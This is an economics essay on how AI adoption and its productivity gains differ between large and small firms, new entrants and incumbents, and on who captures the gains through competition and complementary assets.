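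Most of these problems make the gap in basic use look larger than it is. But a yes-or-no question can also hide a gap in depth of use, because a firm that already answers yes cannot report that it is using AI more. According to Chatterji and colleagues, organisations that had joined ChatGPT Enterprise between January 2024 and June 2025 were generating nearly four times as much text with it by March 2026 as in June 2025, an increase that would not have changed any adoption rate.

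### Measured gains by size

The strongest evidence that larger firms gain more comes from Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank. They found that AI raised adopters' labour productivity by 4% on average, with medium-sized and large firms gaining significantly more than small ones.

Comparing users with non-users could not have shown this, because productive firms may be the first to buy AI. The researchers therefore matched each European firm with US firms of the same sector and size, and with similar innovation, investment, management and outside finance. They then used the US firms' adoption rate as an instrumental variable to predict whether the European firm would adopt AI. A Spanish furniture maker's good year cannot change how many American furniture makers use AI, so the prediction should avoid that problem.

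The method fails if something other than AI raised productivity in the same kinds of firm on both sides of the Atlantic. Cloud software is one candidate, since it spread through many of the same sectors. The American comparison group was small, at about 800 firms. The survey grouped big data analytics with AI and, according to Castellacci, covered 2019 to 2024, so the 4% is mostly not a result about chatbots.

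The European gain came from capital deepening, meaning each worker had more equipment, software or other capital to work with. Part of the extra output must therefore pay for that capital rather than go to profit or wages. Baslandze and colleagues found hardly any capital deepening in 2025 at the typical US firm, which mostly rented its AI. The European estimate may therefore describe a more expensive kind of adoption than most small firms are now trying.

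Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported far smaller effects. Nine in ten saw no effect over three years, and productivity rose by an average of 0.29% across all firms. If AI had no effect on firms that didn't use it, the average gain for those that did was about 0.4%, a tenth of the European figure. The executives may have overlooked gains or credited them to something else. Many of their firms had also adopted AI only recently, and an early chatbot subscription is a smaller change than new data systems.

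Other evidence is closer to the executives' view. Ferrando and colleagues found no significant difference in average productivity between euro-area users and non-users, though users in information technology and research were more likely to report gains. Siedschlag and Duran (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity*, tracked Irish firms from 2013 to 2024 and compared those that adopted AI with similar firms that had not. The average gain was small, slow to appear and short-lived, but it was larger, faster and longer-lasting where firms used AI for a specific purpose, such as marketing, administration or computer security, or to automate a workflow. This gives some support to the idea that finding the right use matters more than having the tool.

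#### Where the large firms' lead comes from

The US finance executives expected AI to raise productivity in 2026 by 2.41% at firms with at least 500 employees and by 1.62% at smaller ones. The survey defines productivity as revenue per employee, which can rise because revenue grows or because headcount falls, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean that AI works better in large firms.

Executives at large and small firms expected AI to increase sales by almost the same amount, about 1.8%. But large firms expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.7%, while small firms expected an increase of about 0.1%. That difference of 0.8 percentage points accounts for nearly all of the gap in productivity. When asked directly about output per worker, executives in the two groups gave nearly the same answer, 3.1% at large firms and 3.0% at small ones.

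In these forecasts, AI raises sales about as much at small firms as at large ones. Large firms use more of the gain to cut payroll, and their owners can keep the savings as profit if prices and other costs stay the same. Small firms use the gain to grow. Yotzov and colleagues similarly found that larger British firms expected both bigger productivity gains and bigger job losses from AI. These are all forecasts, and a small firm may expect fewer job cuts simply because it can't spare any of its six employees.

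There is no sign yet in the euro area that customers are getting a share of the productivity gains from AI through lower prices. Firms that made significant use of AI expected their selling prices to rise over the next year by about 0.85 percentage points more than non-users did. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that these firms may be passing on the cost of their investment, selling something better, or gaining market power. The gains would be divided differently in each case.

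#### What happened before generative AI

Older findings on firm size also conflict. Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk, Alex He and James Hodson measured US firms' investment in AI between 2010 and 2018 by counting AI skills in employees' CVs and job adverts. According to Castellacci's summary, they found that firms that invested in AI grew faster, mainly by developing new products, and that the growth was concentrated among larger firms.

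Gozen, Gunes and Karaca (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, trade, and firm dynamics*, used the same group's data for 2007 to 2018 and reached a different conclusion. They paired firms that employed AI-skilled workers with firms in the same industry that had none but were similar in size, age, profit margin and market value. The firms with AI workers had 18.6% higher sales on average, and the advantage lasted for at least five years. It was smaller for very large firms, possibly because they had already made the easiest improvements.

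Small firms made their extra sales mainly at home, while large ones made theirs mainly abroad. One plausible reason is that a large exporter already has foreign distributors and can sell more through them, whereas a small firm would have to find distributors first. The researchers did not test this explanation. If it is right, AI improved what each firm could sell but did little to change which markets it could reach.

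Two studies that share data disagree about whether large firms gained more. Matching firms on market value means that even the "small" ones were probably publicly listed. An AI worker in 2015 was a specialist who built prediction models, while a small firm today can rent a language model for a small fee. I would not use either result to predict how a chatbot would affect a neighbourhood business.

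### Size, or what comes with size

Large firms tend to have better-trained staff, more digital records and more formal management. Any of these could explain why they use AI more, in which case a small firm with the same advantages would use it just as much.

Firm size seems to matter somewhat on its own. Yotzov and colleagues compared British firms while holding constant their industry, productivity, pay, age and the average age of their directors, and found that firms with more employees were still more likely to use AI. This fits with fixed costs, which larger firms can spread over more workers even when they are otherwise similar to smaller ones. More productive and better-paying firms were also more likely to use AI, while firms with older directors were less likely to.

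Management is the main rival explanation. Poquiz and Nguyen used a British survey that scores firms on practices such as setting targets, reviewing performance and promoting on merit. In 2023, AI use was higher among firms with higher management scores. But users and non-users had almost identical productivity, which differs from what Yotzov and colleagues found two years later. Only 10% of the surveyed firms used AI in 2023, so timing may explain the difference.

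Surveys of workers also suggest that management matters. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly aimed at explaining national differences, found that AI use was closely linked to how firms manage their personnel and whether they encourage staff to use it. A small firm's owner can easily give that encouragement in person. But large firms usually score better on formal management, which may explain some of the apparent effect of size.

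Skills and data seem to matter most when firms try to turn AI use into productivity gains. Ferrando and colleagues describe work by Flavio Calvino and two co-authors on firms in 15 OECD countries, which found that larger firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to use AI than small ones. AI users were more productive than non-users, but the difference shrank once the researchers accounted for staff skills and digital infrastructure. Much of the apparent return to AI therefore came from skills and infrastructure these firms already had. In the European study, Aldasoro and colleagues also found that investment in software, data and training supported the gain from AI.

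Ferrando and colleagues also describe a study of French firms, in which the link between AI and productivity held mainly for firms that developed AI in-house. Firms that relied on outside products showed no significant advantage. This could mean that a tool anyone can buy gives no firm an advantage, or that only firms with strong engineers build their own AI and they would have been productive anyway. Most small firms buy their AI tools, so either explanation would leave them with little measured gain.

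Small firms can acquire some of these things, such as clean data and staff training, but they may struggle to pay for them. In the euro area, both current AI use and planned AI investment at small and medium-sized firms were associated with access to bank loans, whereas planned investment at large firms was not. Banks prefer to lend against assets they can sell if the borrower fails, so a delivery van is better collateral than a cleaned-up customer database or a week of training.

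I think a firm's size probably affects whether it adopts AI, while its skills, data and management have more influence on how much it gains. The evidence for the second claim is weaker, because no experiment has given small firms the staff and systems of large ones and measured the effect.

### Whether the gap is closing

Recent official figures do not show small firms catching up in AI adoption. Between December 2025 and May 2026, AI use rose among US firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones, according to the Census Bureau. In Britain, the share of large firms using AI rose from under 20% in 2023 to 44% in 2025, while the share of small firms using it rose much less.

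An earlier version of the study by Baslandze and colleagues, a survey of American finance executives, reported that fewer than half of small firms had invested in AI by the end of 2025, but that many more planned to in 2026. The study counted firms with up to 499 employees as small, so any increase may have come from those with 50 or 200 employees, with adoption unchanged among the smallest businesses.

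Whether the adoption gap between large and small firms is narrowing can also depend on how it is measured. In the Indeed data, the share of adopters among the smallest third of firms more than quadrupled between 2018 and 2025, from 0.3% to 1.3%. Among the largest third, it roughly doubled, to 11.1%. The ratio between the two shares therefore fell, but the difference in percentage points grew. The difference is more relevant to a small firm that competes with large ones, because it shows how many more of its large rivals now have the tool.

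Figures from business groups look better for small firms. In the Chambers of Commerce surveys, AI use rose from 23% in 2023 to 54% in early 2026. But the respondents are members who chose to answer, and the surveys include too few large firms to show whether large firms adopted it faster. Young firms of any size use AI more than their size would suggest.

Telling firms how many of their competitors have invested in AI may be a cheap way to speed up adoption. In the December 2025 survey, about 80% of euro-area firms underestimated how many firms like them had done so, by an average of 18 percentage points. The researchers told a random half of the firms the true figure. Those firms then planned to put a larger share of their total investment into AI than the others did, by nearly 2 percentage points on average. The overall average share was 9%. But large firms had underestimated their competitors'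 adoption by more than small firms had, so the same information could prompt large firms to invest more as well.

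## Whether AI helps new firms start and grow

Surveys of AI use mostly cover existing firms. AI may matter more to people who have not opened a business yet, because much of the early work is writing advertisements, contracts, a business plan and the first version of the software. Language models can now produce a usable draft of each.

### Why cheap entry may not make entrants richer

A founder has to pay for most development, marketing and legal work before the first sale, which keeps out people with little money or experience. If AI does part of that work, the founder can start with fewer partners and less borrowed money. Some businesses that were once too small to support any specialists also become worth starting.

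Every would-be founder can buy the same AI tools, so competition can erode the profit from lower costs. Suppose people who want help planning meals spend $600,000 a year on apps, and running an app costs $100,000 a year however many customers it has. Six apps can share the market and break even. AI then halves the cost to $50,000. At first the six apps each earn $50,000 in profit, but this attracts new apps until there are twelve, each taking in $50,000 and breaking even. The first six have lost half their sales, and the newcomers earn no more than they would in an ordinary job. Customers have twice as many apps to choose from, and may pay less if the apps compete on price.

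In this example, the number of firms equals the size of the market divided by the cost of running one firm, so any fall in cost increases the number of firms, not the profit per firm. Real founders do better if they have something their rivals lack, or if they enter early and rivals are slow to follow. A rise in new firms is therefore good evidence that AI has made entry easier, but weak evidence that entrants are capturing the gain.

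### More new firms in China and the United States

The largest study of firm entry so far comes from China. In *AI as "Co-founder"*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) used the official records of 12.8 million firms registered between 2021 and 2024, excluding self-employed traders. They divided the country into hexagons of about five square kilometres and classed a hexagon as "high-AI" if someone there had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019, which they took as a sign that people nearby knew how to work with AI. These made up 6% of hexagons. They then compared the change in registrations after ChatGPT's release between high-AI hexagons and other parts of the same city. ChatGPT was not officially available in mainland China, but people reached it through proxies, and Chinese companies soon released substitutes.

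High-AI hexagons gained about five more new firms per quarter than the others. Over eight quarters and 10,183 hexagons, that is roughly 410,000 firms, or 6% of all firms registered in China in that time. The gain came entirely from small firms, those with registered capital below 1 million yuan (about $140,000). Small-firm registrations rose by 7.7 per hexagon, while large-firm registrations fell by 3.1.

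Skills specific to AI seem to matter more than a general talent for invention. Cai and colleagues found no significant rise in new firms in places with unusually many patents in other fields. The increase linked to AI was largest in retail and business services, and it was about four times as large among firms that apply AI as among those that supply the technology behind it. Construction and manufacturing had little change or a decline. Among new small firms, the share with a founder who had recently started another company fell by 2.5 percentage points, which suggests that AI helped first-time founders most.

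The average number of executives at a new firm fell by only 0.016, from a little over two, although Cai and colleagues call AI a "digital cofounder". If AI is replacing human cofounders, it is doing so at very few firms, or those cofounders would not have been registered as executives.

The researchers can also only partly rule out recovery from Covid as an explanation. China dropped most of its Covid restrictions in December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT came out, and catering and entertainment were among the sectors where registrations rose. Comparing places within one city removes any recovery that the whole city shared, but not a stronger recovery in busy commercial districts, which are also where AI patents tend to be. One of the study's checks counts against this explanation, because places where more firms had opened before 2019 than their AI patents would predict gained only 1.2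 additional small firms per quarter. But that check split all the hexagons in half, so the "busy" half included many quiet ones.

A change in company law could explain some of the shift from large firms to small ones, but not the rise in the total. Since July 2024, owners of new Chinese companies have had five years to pay in the capital they register, whereas before they could take much longer. Some founders may simply have responded by registering less capital.

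The 6% figure also depends partly on a few places with very large increases. When Cai and colleagues capped extreme values, the gain fell from five firms per quarter to between 2.5 and 3.7, which would lower the national share to between 3% and 4.4%. AI probably helped more small firms open in China, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and registration records do not show whether a firm ever sold anything.

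Evidence from the US is similar. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* describes a study of nearly 95,000 US startups founded between 2018 and 2021. After ChatGPT's release, the number of active startups rose by about 7% in the sectors with more AI exposure, while the most exposed startups cut their staff by about 8%. The two effects roughly cancelled out, leaving total startup employment unchanged. About half of the workers who lost their jobs were still unemployed up to six months later, and many of those who found work took lower-paid jobs.

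Venture capital firms that invest mainly in industries exposed to AI made about 8% more investments, but their first funding rounds were about 12% smaller. Together, these changes imply that the firms put about 5% less money into first rounds overall (1.08 × 0.88 ≈ 0.95) and spread it over more companies. This is consistent with crowding, but it could also mean that each startup needed less money.

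Total counts of new American businesses are harder to interpret. Applications to start a business jumped in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and have stayed high, so a large number today is not by itself evidence that AI has had an effect. Survival data would be more useful. About half of new US businesses have historically closed within five years, but no firm founded since ChatGPT's release is that old yet.

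### Startups with the same tools

Even if everyone can buy the tools, some entrants may gain more by using them better. The experiment with 515 startups tested this by showing one group how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. That group went on to earn 1.9 times the revenue of the rest. According to Buteau, in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, each startup got about $25,000 in credits and tools, plus three hours of technical training a week. The groups differed only in what they covered in a weekly one-hour workshop. In one group, 260 startups had standard lessons about finding customers and testing ideas, while the other 255 studied companies such as Gamma, where a single product manager could release new features without an engineering team.

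The second group found 2.7 more uses for AI on average than the first. Both groups used it about equally for research and drafting, but the second used it more in product development, strategy and daily operations, where using AI means changing how tasks fit together. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard reports that one company in the programme replaced a chain of dispatcher, scheduler, bookkeeper and debt collector with a series of AI modules.

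*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), the working paper on the experiment, also reports that the startups in this group completed 12% more tasks and were 18% more likely to win paying customers. They wanted 39.5% less outside investment (about $220,000 per firm) and no more staff than the others.

That last result matters for who captures the gains, because outside investors take a share of the company in return for their money. If $220,000 was a 39.5% cut, the other startups wanted about $557,000. At a valuation of $3 million, founders would give up 19% of their company to raise that sum and 11% to raise $337,000. But these amounts are what founders said they hoped to raise, and weeks of reading about tiny, efficient companies may have led some to name a smaller number.

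The revenue figure is an average, and startup revenue is very uneven, so a typical founder should not expect revenue to double. Suppose nine of ten startups earn $1,000 each and the tenth earns $41,000, for a total of $50,000. If the tenth earned $86,000 instead, the group's revenue would be 1.9 times as high, but the other nine founders would have gained nothing. The experiment was not that extreme, but the gains in revenue were largest among the top tenth of firms. Similarly, AI advice in the Kenyan trial helped owners whose businesses were already doing well.

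The follow-up was also short. The programme lasted about ten weeks, and in that time one of its success stories went from nothing to $40,000 in revenue and four customers. That is a good start, but the firm could easily lose two of those customers. *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), the plan registered before the study, lists survival six months after the programme as one of three main outcomes and revenue as a secondary one. The working paper came out in March 2026, before the six months were up. Researchers register their main outcomes in advance so that they cannot choose the most striking result afterwards, so the survival figures deserve at least as much attention as the 1.9 figure.

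Even with those limits, the experiment is better evidence than most on what holds young firms back, because founders were randomly assigned to see the case studies. It measured the value of knowing where to apply AI. It did not compare startups that had AI with startups that did not, or either group with established firms. The advantage may not last once the ideas are common knowledge, since it came from a few hours of case studies that any competitor could also read.

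### Small businesses that kept paying for AI

Venture-style startups are a tiny part of the economy. The best recent figures on ordinary small businesses come from *Scaling up* (2026), by the JPMorganChase Institute, the bank's research arm. It used the bank's transaction records for about 124,000 small businesses to compare those that paid for AI regularly with those that had tried it but did not keep it up.

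Lichtenberg (2026), in *Small businesses using AI made $47,000 more in a year, JPMorganChase finds*, reports that small businesses that regularly used AI took in about $47,000 more than the comparison group in their first year of use. That is about 4% of the $1.2 million the average regular user had taken in the year before. Their expenses also rose by about $31,000, and profit margins stayed largely unchanged.

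These businesses appear to have grown, with owners' profit rising roughly in line with sales. The $16,000 difference between the two estimates is too uncertain to treat as the owner's gain from AI. It is only 1.3% of $1.2 million, so small errors in either estimate could erase or double it. Bank records also leave out the value of any extra hours the owner may have worked.

Very little of the extra spending went on AI itself. The series' first report, JPMorganChase Institute's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026), put median spending at $20 to $30 a month for firms that began paying in 2024. That is at most $360 a year, or about 1% of the $31,000. In more recent card data from Chase (2026), most of the small businesses that paid for AI in July 2026 spent no more than $50 that month. Software and digital marketing took a larger share of the firms' card spending, and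 some of the rest of the $31,000 presumably went on the ordinary costs of serving more customers, such as stock and wages.

AI may not have caused the growth at all, because firms may keep a subscription as a result of doing well. Comparing regular users with firms that had also tried AI is sensible, since both had owners curious enough to pay for it once, but it doesn't rule this out. A caterer who wins a big contract has more menus and quotes to write, so she keeps the chatbot. One who loses her best client cancels it to save money. In the data, the first is a regular user and the second is a firm that only tried AI, and their revenues would differ even if the chatbot had helped neither. The gap is only 4%, so this sorting could explain much of it.

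Revenue gains differed greatly by firm age. From month 13 to month 18, revenue was 6.1% higher than the comparison group's for firms aged three years or less and 7.3% higher for those aged four to seven. Firms aged eight years or more showed no statistically significant revenue gain over the full 18 months. They may have gained something, but a lasting gain as large as the younger firms' would probably have shown up.

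Newer firms are also more likely to pay for AI from the start. The first report grouped firms by founding year and measured how long it took for 10% of each group to have paid for an AI service at least once. The last column adds that time to the middle of the founding year.

| Founded in | Paid for AI in first month | Months until 10% had paid | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.2% | 77 | December 2025 |
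| 2020 | 1.7% | 62 | September 2025 |
| 2021 | 1.7% | 51 | October 2025 |
| 2022 | 1.5% | 37 | August 2025 |
| 2023 | 1.6% | 23 | June 2025 |
| 2024 | 4.1% | 15 | October 2025 |
| 2025 | 6.5% | 6 | January 2026 |

The 2025 firms reached 10% almost 13 times faster than the 2019 firms, according to the JPMorganChase Institute, but this comparison seems to overstate the advantage of being new. Every group reached 10% between mid-2025 and the start of 2026, because cheap AI services had become common by then. A firm founded in 2019 could not have bought ChatGPT in its first three years. Being new still seems to help, since the 2025 firms got as far in half a year of business as the 2019 firms did in the three years after ChatGPT's release.

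Small businesses with employees are also more likely to adopt AI. Lichtenberg reports that 26.1% of them had done so by December 2025, against 15.3% of those without employees. But firms without employees are far more numerous, and these figures, with the overall rate of 17.7%, imply that such firms made up about two thirds of adopters. The records also miss free accounts, which may be all that a sole trader needs.

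### Companies built around AI

Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, studied startups from Y Combinator, a Californian programme for new companies, and other US firms backed by venture capital. They call a firm "AI-native" if it is built around AI, both in how its people work and in what it sells. These firms had 25% fewer employees than other startups of the same age and industry but similar valuations, so their value per employee was about a third higher (1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.33).

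Engineers also make up a 13% larger share of their staff, while the shares of managers and of entry-level workers are each about 15% smaller. The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* adds that their recruits are more often senior, male, based in Silicon Valley and from elite universities. AI may have let more first-time founders register small firms in China, but the best-funded American startups have few openings for beginners.

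Kim and Koning attribute the smaller teams mainly to AI in the product. A startup that sells accounting software used to need accountants to handle the cases its software could not. If a model inside the product handles those cases, the startup can take on more customers without growing its staff at the same rate.

Valuations reflect what investors think a company will be worth, and investors have been eager to own anything to do with AI. Similar valuations could therefore mean that small teams create as much value as larger ones, or that investors are overpaying for companies associated with AI. Having fewer employees does not necessarily lower a firm's costs either. In *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever*, a note on data from Carta, which manages share records for startups, Walker (2026) observes that AI-native firms spend as much as ever because the bill for running AI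 models replaces the payroll, so the money no longer paid to workers does not go to the founders.

Paul Cheek, a senior lecturer at MIT, says AI-driven companies are "stealing market share from incumbent organizations faster than ever before" (quoted in Vereckey, *Why AI-driven enterprises are the future of entrepreneurship*). His evidence is a handful of examples, such as Bolt.new, an app-building tool that had $1.3 million in yearly subscription revenue per employee five months after its founding. This shows that the company is very productive, but not whether it took sales from incumbents. Cheek also runs an institute devoted to AI-driven companies and has a book coming out about them. The institute's own ranking of AI use among large listed companies is led by Nvidia, Amazon, Meta and the energy firm SLB, so incumbents can evidently be very good at using AI too.

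### Do old processes hold incumbents back?

A popular explanation for the difference between young and old firms is that old firms add AI to their existing processes, while new firms can design their processes around it. The argument draws on the economic historian Paul David's account of American factories around 1900, which Lichtenberg retells. Many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric one but kept everything else, including the belts that drove every machine from one central shaft. Productivity hardly rose until the 1920s, after manufacturers had built single-storey plants with a motor on each machine.

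The bank's data are consistent with that explanation but cannot show whether it is correct. Chi Mac, who co-wrote the report, told Lichtenberg that it was "a hypothesis that is consistent with what we see" and that older firms might instead lack the staff or money to make full use of AI. They may also have less room to grow. A twelve-year-old restaurant that fills its tables every night gains little revenue from better advertising, even if its kitchen is modern, while a two-year-old one with empty tables gains a lot. An owner close to retirement may also use AI to work shorter days, a benefit that revenue data would not capture.

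A better test comes from American manufacturing before generative AI. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) linked two Census Bureau surveys, from 2017 and 2021, to factory performance records. At first, one standard deviation more AI use went with 1.33% lower productivity, after allowing for many other differences between plants. A second method gave a loss of about 44%, but only for plants whose decision to adopt depended on whether they had people with AI skills. A number that large is best taken as a sign that adoption went badly for unprepared plants. Older plants accounted for much of the loss. Among younger plants, the same difference in AI use went with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity over the four years.

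McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of the older plants' losses to giving up management practices that had worked, which is almost the reverse of the popular explanation. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the research, older firms struggled to keep tracking performance indicators and production targets while adopting AI. Suppose a plant reviews its defect rate every morning and then installs a camera system that spots faulty parts. If the manager drops the meeting too soon, relying on the camera instead, nobody asks why the defect rate is rising.

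The startup experiment gives another reason for doubt. Its firms were young and had few old processes to defend. Yet those that did not see the case studies of how others had redesigned their work did not redesign their own, and used AI mostly for obvious tasks. Some of the difficulty that old firms seem to have because of their established processes may come from the same lack of ideas, which is much easier to fix.

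The evidence therefore suggests only that older firms have more trouble with AI in the first years, partly because it disrupts their routines. It is unclear how far this applies to chatbots, since adding one to a sales office disrupts much less than putting machine vision on a production line. A slow start also does an incumbent little harm if its customers, licences or brand keep rivals away in the meantime.

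Large incumbents may also be able to offset the early losses from adopting AI with gains at their other plants. McElheran and colleagues estimate that when a company with several plants used AI in some of them, labour productivity in its other plants was about 40% higher. This estimate comes from the same kind of method as the 44% loss and is just as rough. But if AI use in one plant does raise productivity in others, a company with ten factories can take the early losses in one and benefit in the other nine. A thirty-year-old family firm with a single site has the same old routines but no other plants to make up for the losses.

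## How competition and complementary assets decide who keeps the gain

An incumbent can be slow to adopt AI as long as no rival can undercut it. Once rivals can, part of the saving from AI goes to customers. How much they get depends on how many firms compete and how many of those firms have the tool.

### How far a saving lowers the price

Economists often work this out with the Cournot model, named after a nineteenth-century French economist. Each firm decides how much to sell, and the price settles where customers buy all of it. Suppose n firms sell the same service at a price P = a − bQ, where Q is their total sales, a is the price at which nobody buys, and b is the fall in price for each extra unit sold. A firm keeps expanding until its margin on one more unit (the price minus its unit cost) only just covers what it loses by lowering the price of everything else it sells. Adding up that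 condition for all n firms gives:

P = (a + the sum of all n firms' unit costs) ÷ (n + 1)

If unit cost falls by the same amount at all n firms, the price falls by n/(n + 1) of that amount. If only one firm's cost falls, the price falls by 1/(n + 1) of the saving.

In this example, four design studios like the earlier one each spend $100 on a job and charge $120. An AI tool can cut the cost of a job by $30. If all four studios adopt it, the price falls by $24 and each studio's margin rises by $6. If only one adopts it, the price falls by $6 and that studio's margin rises by $24, while the other three studios' margins fall by $6. The table assumes that clients order 200 jobs a month, minus one for every dollar of the price.

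| | Before AI | All four adopt | Only one adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per job | $120 | $96 | $114 |
| Margin per job, studio with AI | | $26 | $44 |
| Monthly profit, studio with AI | | $676 | $1,936 |
| Margin per job, studio without AI | $20 | | $14 |
| Monthly profit, studio without AI | $400 | | $196 |

The early adopter's profit falls to $1,444 a month when a second studio gets the tool and to $1,024 when a third does. By then the last studio without it earns $4 a month. So a firm may still need AI even if it gains little from it once every firm has it.

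Customers also gain from buying more at the lower price. Economists measure their total gain as consumer surplus, the difference between the most customers would have paid and what they do pay. When all four studios adopt AI, clients' surplus rises by $2,208 a month and the studios' combined profit rises by $1,104, so clients get two thirds of the gain.

These results assume that the studios' work is interchangeable, that demand follows a straight line, that each studio's cost per job is constant, and that no studio opens or closes. They also assume that the tool lowers the cost of every job. A tool that halved a fixed cost, such as the yearly accounts, would leave the price unchanged until the saving drew in new competitors.

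Changing the assumptions can change the result a great deal. *Pass-through* is the share of a cost change that reaches the price. *Pass‐through in a concentrated industry* reports that in cement it was more than 100% when costs changed for the whole market, which can happen when demand is curved. *Does competition increase pass-through?* shows that if unit costs rise even modestly with output, as they would if busy studios paid overtime, more competition usually lowers pass-through instead of raising it. The difference between a shared and a private saving is more dependable. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, found some evidence that firms pass on industry-wide cost changes more fully than their own, though few studies had tested it.

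Many of the studio's clients are also businesses, so the saving may reach households only if those clients lower their own prices too. RBB Economics calculates the overall pass-through rate by multiplying the rates at each stage. If the studios pass on 80% of the $30 and a bakery chain that buys their designs passes on 80% of what it saves, shoppers get $19.20.

### What AI is worth to the people who use it

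People who use chatbots directly gain even if no firm cuts its prices, because most of them pay little or nothing for the chatbot. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated this gain for the United States. In July 2025 and March 2026, they asked AI users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a payment. Each person was offered one amount, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value of a month's access.

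That average was $98 in 2025 and $124.50 in 2026. With 115 million users, the 2026 figure comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion. A later update, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the total at $183 billion for July 2026. The growth since March came from new users, while the value per user fell slightly.

A small group of enthusiasts accounts for much of this value. In March 2026, half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11, while 12% refused even $500. The researchers capped each valuation at $500, so that 12% contributed about $60 of the $124.50 average. They may value AI at far more, which would make the total too low. In 2024, according to figures from Avinash Collis, who co-wrote the study, 44% of users would have given up AI for a month for $1.

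Nobody in these surveys had to give anything up, and people may answer differently when they do. Three of the researchers had earlier developed the method for other digital goods in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, where they compared it with experiments that had real consequences. People also tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so a supplier could not necessarily charge $124.50.

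The four main suppliers earned about $14.2 billion from consumers worldwide in 2025. Compared with $172 billion of surplus in the United States alone, that would give users at least 92% of the combined total. The comparison leaves out what companies pay for AI, although 49% of respondents used it at work and some of them were probably thinking of their employer's benefit when they answered. It also leaves out people like the studio's clients, who buy from firms that use AI.

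Users probably keep so much of the surplus because they can easily switch products. The average respondent used 2.6 AI products, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. If suppliers merged or withdrew their free versions, they could turn part of the surplus into revenue.

### Teece's theory of who profits from an innovation

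Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators captured about 3% of the total social return on major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. Imitators and suppliers often make more money from an innovation than the firm that had the idea, and Teece set out to explain why in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper.

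He starts by observing that know-how earns nothing until somebody sells or uses it. That nearly always requires other things too, called complementary assets, such as a factory, a sales force or a repair service.

How much it matters who owns the complementary assets depends on appropriability. Appropriability is tight when patents hold up or when rivals can't work out how something is done, as with the formula for Coca-Cola syrup. It is loose when anyone can copy the idea and the law gives little protection. Teece's example is the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for planning problems. An inventor with tight protection has time to build or hire whatever else it needs, but Teece considers such protection the exception.

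When copying is easy, the inventor and its imitators all have the know-how, so none of them can charge extra for it. The profit goes to whoever controls something they all need and cannot quickly get. Generic assets, such as the ordinary machinery used to make running shoes, rarely give their owners this advantage, because many firms own them and compete to offer them.

An asset is specialised when the dependence between it and the innovation is mainly one-way. Container shipping relied heavily on trucks, for example, but truck owners could cheaply go back to hauling flatbeds. An asset is cospecialised when it and the innovation are of little use without each other, as with container ships and the terminals built to unload them. Somebody has to sink money into such assets before knowing whether the innovation will sell, so they are slow to build and hard to rent. Teece argues that a firm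 owning the only such asset could conceivably take all the profit.

A newcomer has its best chance before buyers settle on one basic design. Until then, companies compete on the design itself and sell too little for large factories or sales networks to give much advantage. Afterward, price and volume decide who wins. But a newcomer that enters early also risks building around the wrong design.

### When every firm rents the same tool

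Firms that rent the same AI model are in the position of Teece's inventor after everyone has copied the invention. A clever way of using the model gives only a short lead if competitors can easily learn it. *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (Teece, 2018) applies the same reasoning to deep learning, the technique behind today's models. Much of the software was already free, so a firm needed large amounts of good data and a distinct product to profit from it.

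A complementary asset can limit an AI tool's saving to the firm that owns the asset, even when its competitors use the same tool. Suppose all four studios subscribe to the tool, but it saves $30 a job only for a studio with a large archive of past designs to give it. If one studio has such an archive, the price falls by $6, instead of the $24 it would fall if all four had one.

A licence is among the strongest protections a firm can have, since no software gives an unlicensed bookkeeper the right to sign a company's audit. Private data can also protect a firm well if rivals have nothing similar, as with KPMG's migration records. Existing customers are valuable when switching suppliers is slow or risky. Distribution can be worth more than the product when many sellers need the same route to buyers, although that route often belongs to a platform rather than to one of the sellers.

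Reputation is a less reliable way to keep the gain. Clients who can't tell good AI-assisted work from bad have reason to prefer a provider they know, but a good reputation helps only while clients still want to buy that kind of work. A strong record did not protect the freelancers most exposed to generative AI.

### An incumbent's win and an entrant's

The computerised X-ray scanner is Teece's best-known example of an inventor losing to established firms. EMI, a British company known for records and electronics, developed the scanner and launched it in the United States in 1973. It was far more complicated than the machines hospitals were used to, so buyers needed training and a repair service. EMI had neither and was slow to see that it needed them.

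General Electric and Technicare already sold and serviced medical equipment, and they could take an EMI scanner apart to see how it worked. General Electric began taking orders in 1976. By 1978 Technicare had overtaken EMI, and General Electric soon overtook both. A 1977 rule requiring government approval for expensive hospital equipment also shrank the market. In 1979 EMI's Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for inventing the scanner, but EMI was failing and had to accept a takeover. It still received royalties, but most of the profit went to others.

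A startup that uses a rented AI model to draft insurance claims could lose its market to an established company, as EMI did with the CT scanner. If insurers already buy their claims software from a company that can rent the same model, that company can add the feature to its next release and sell it through a service team the startup doesn't have.

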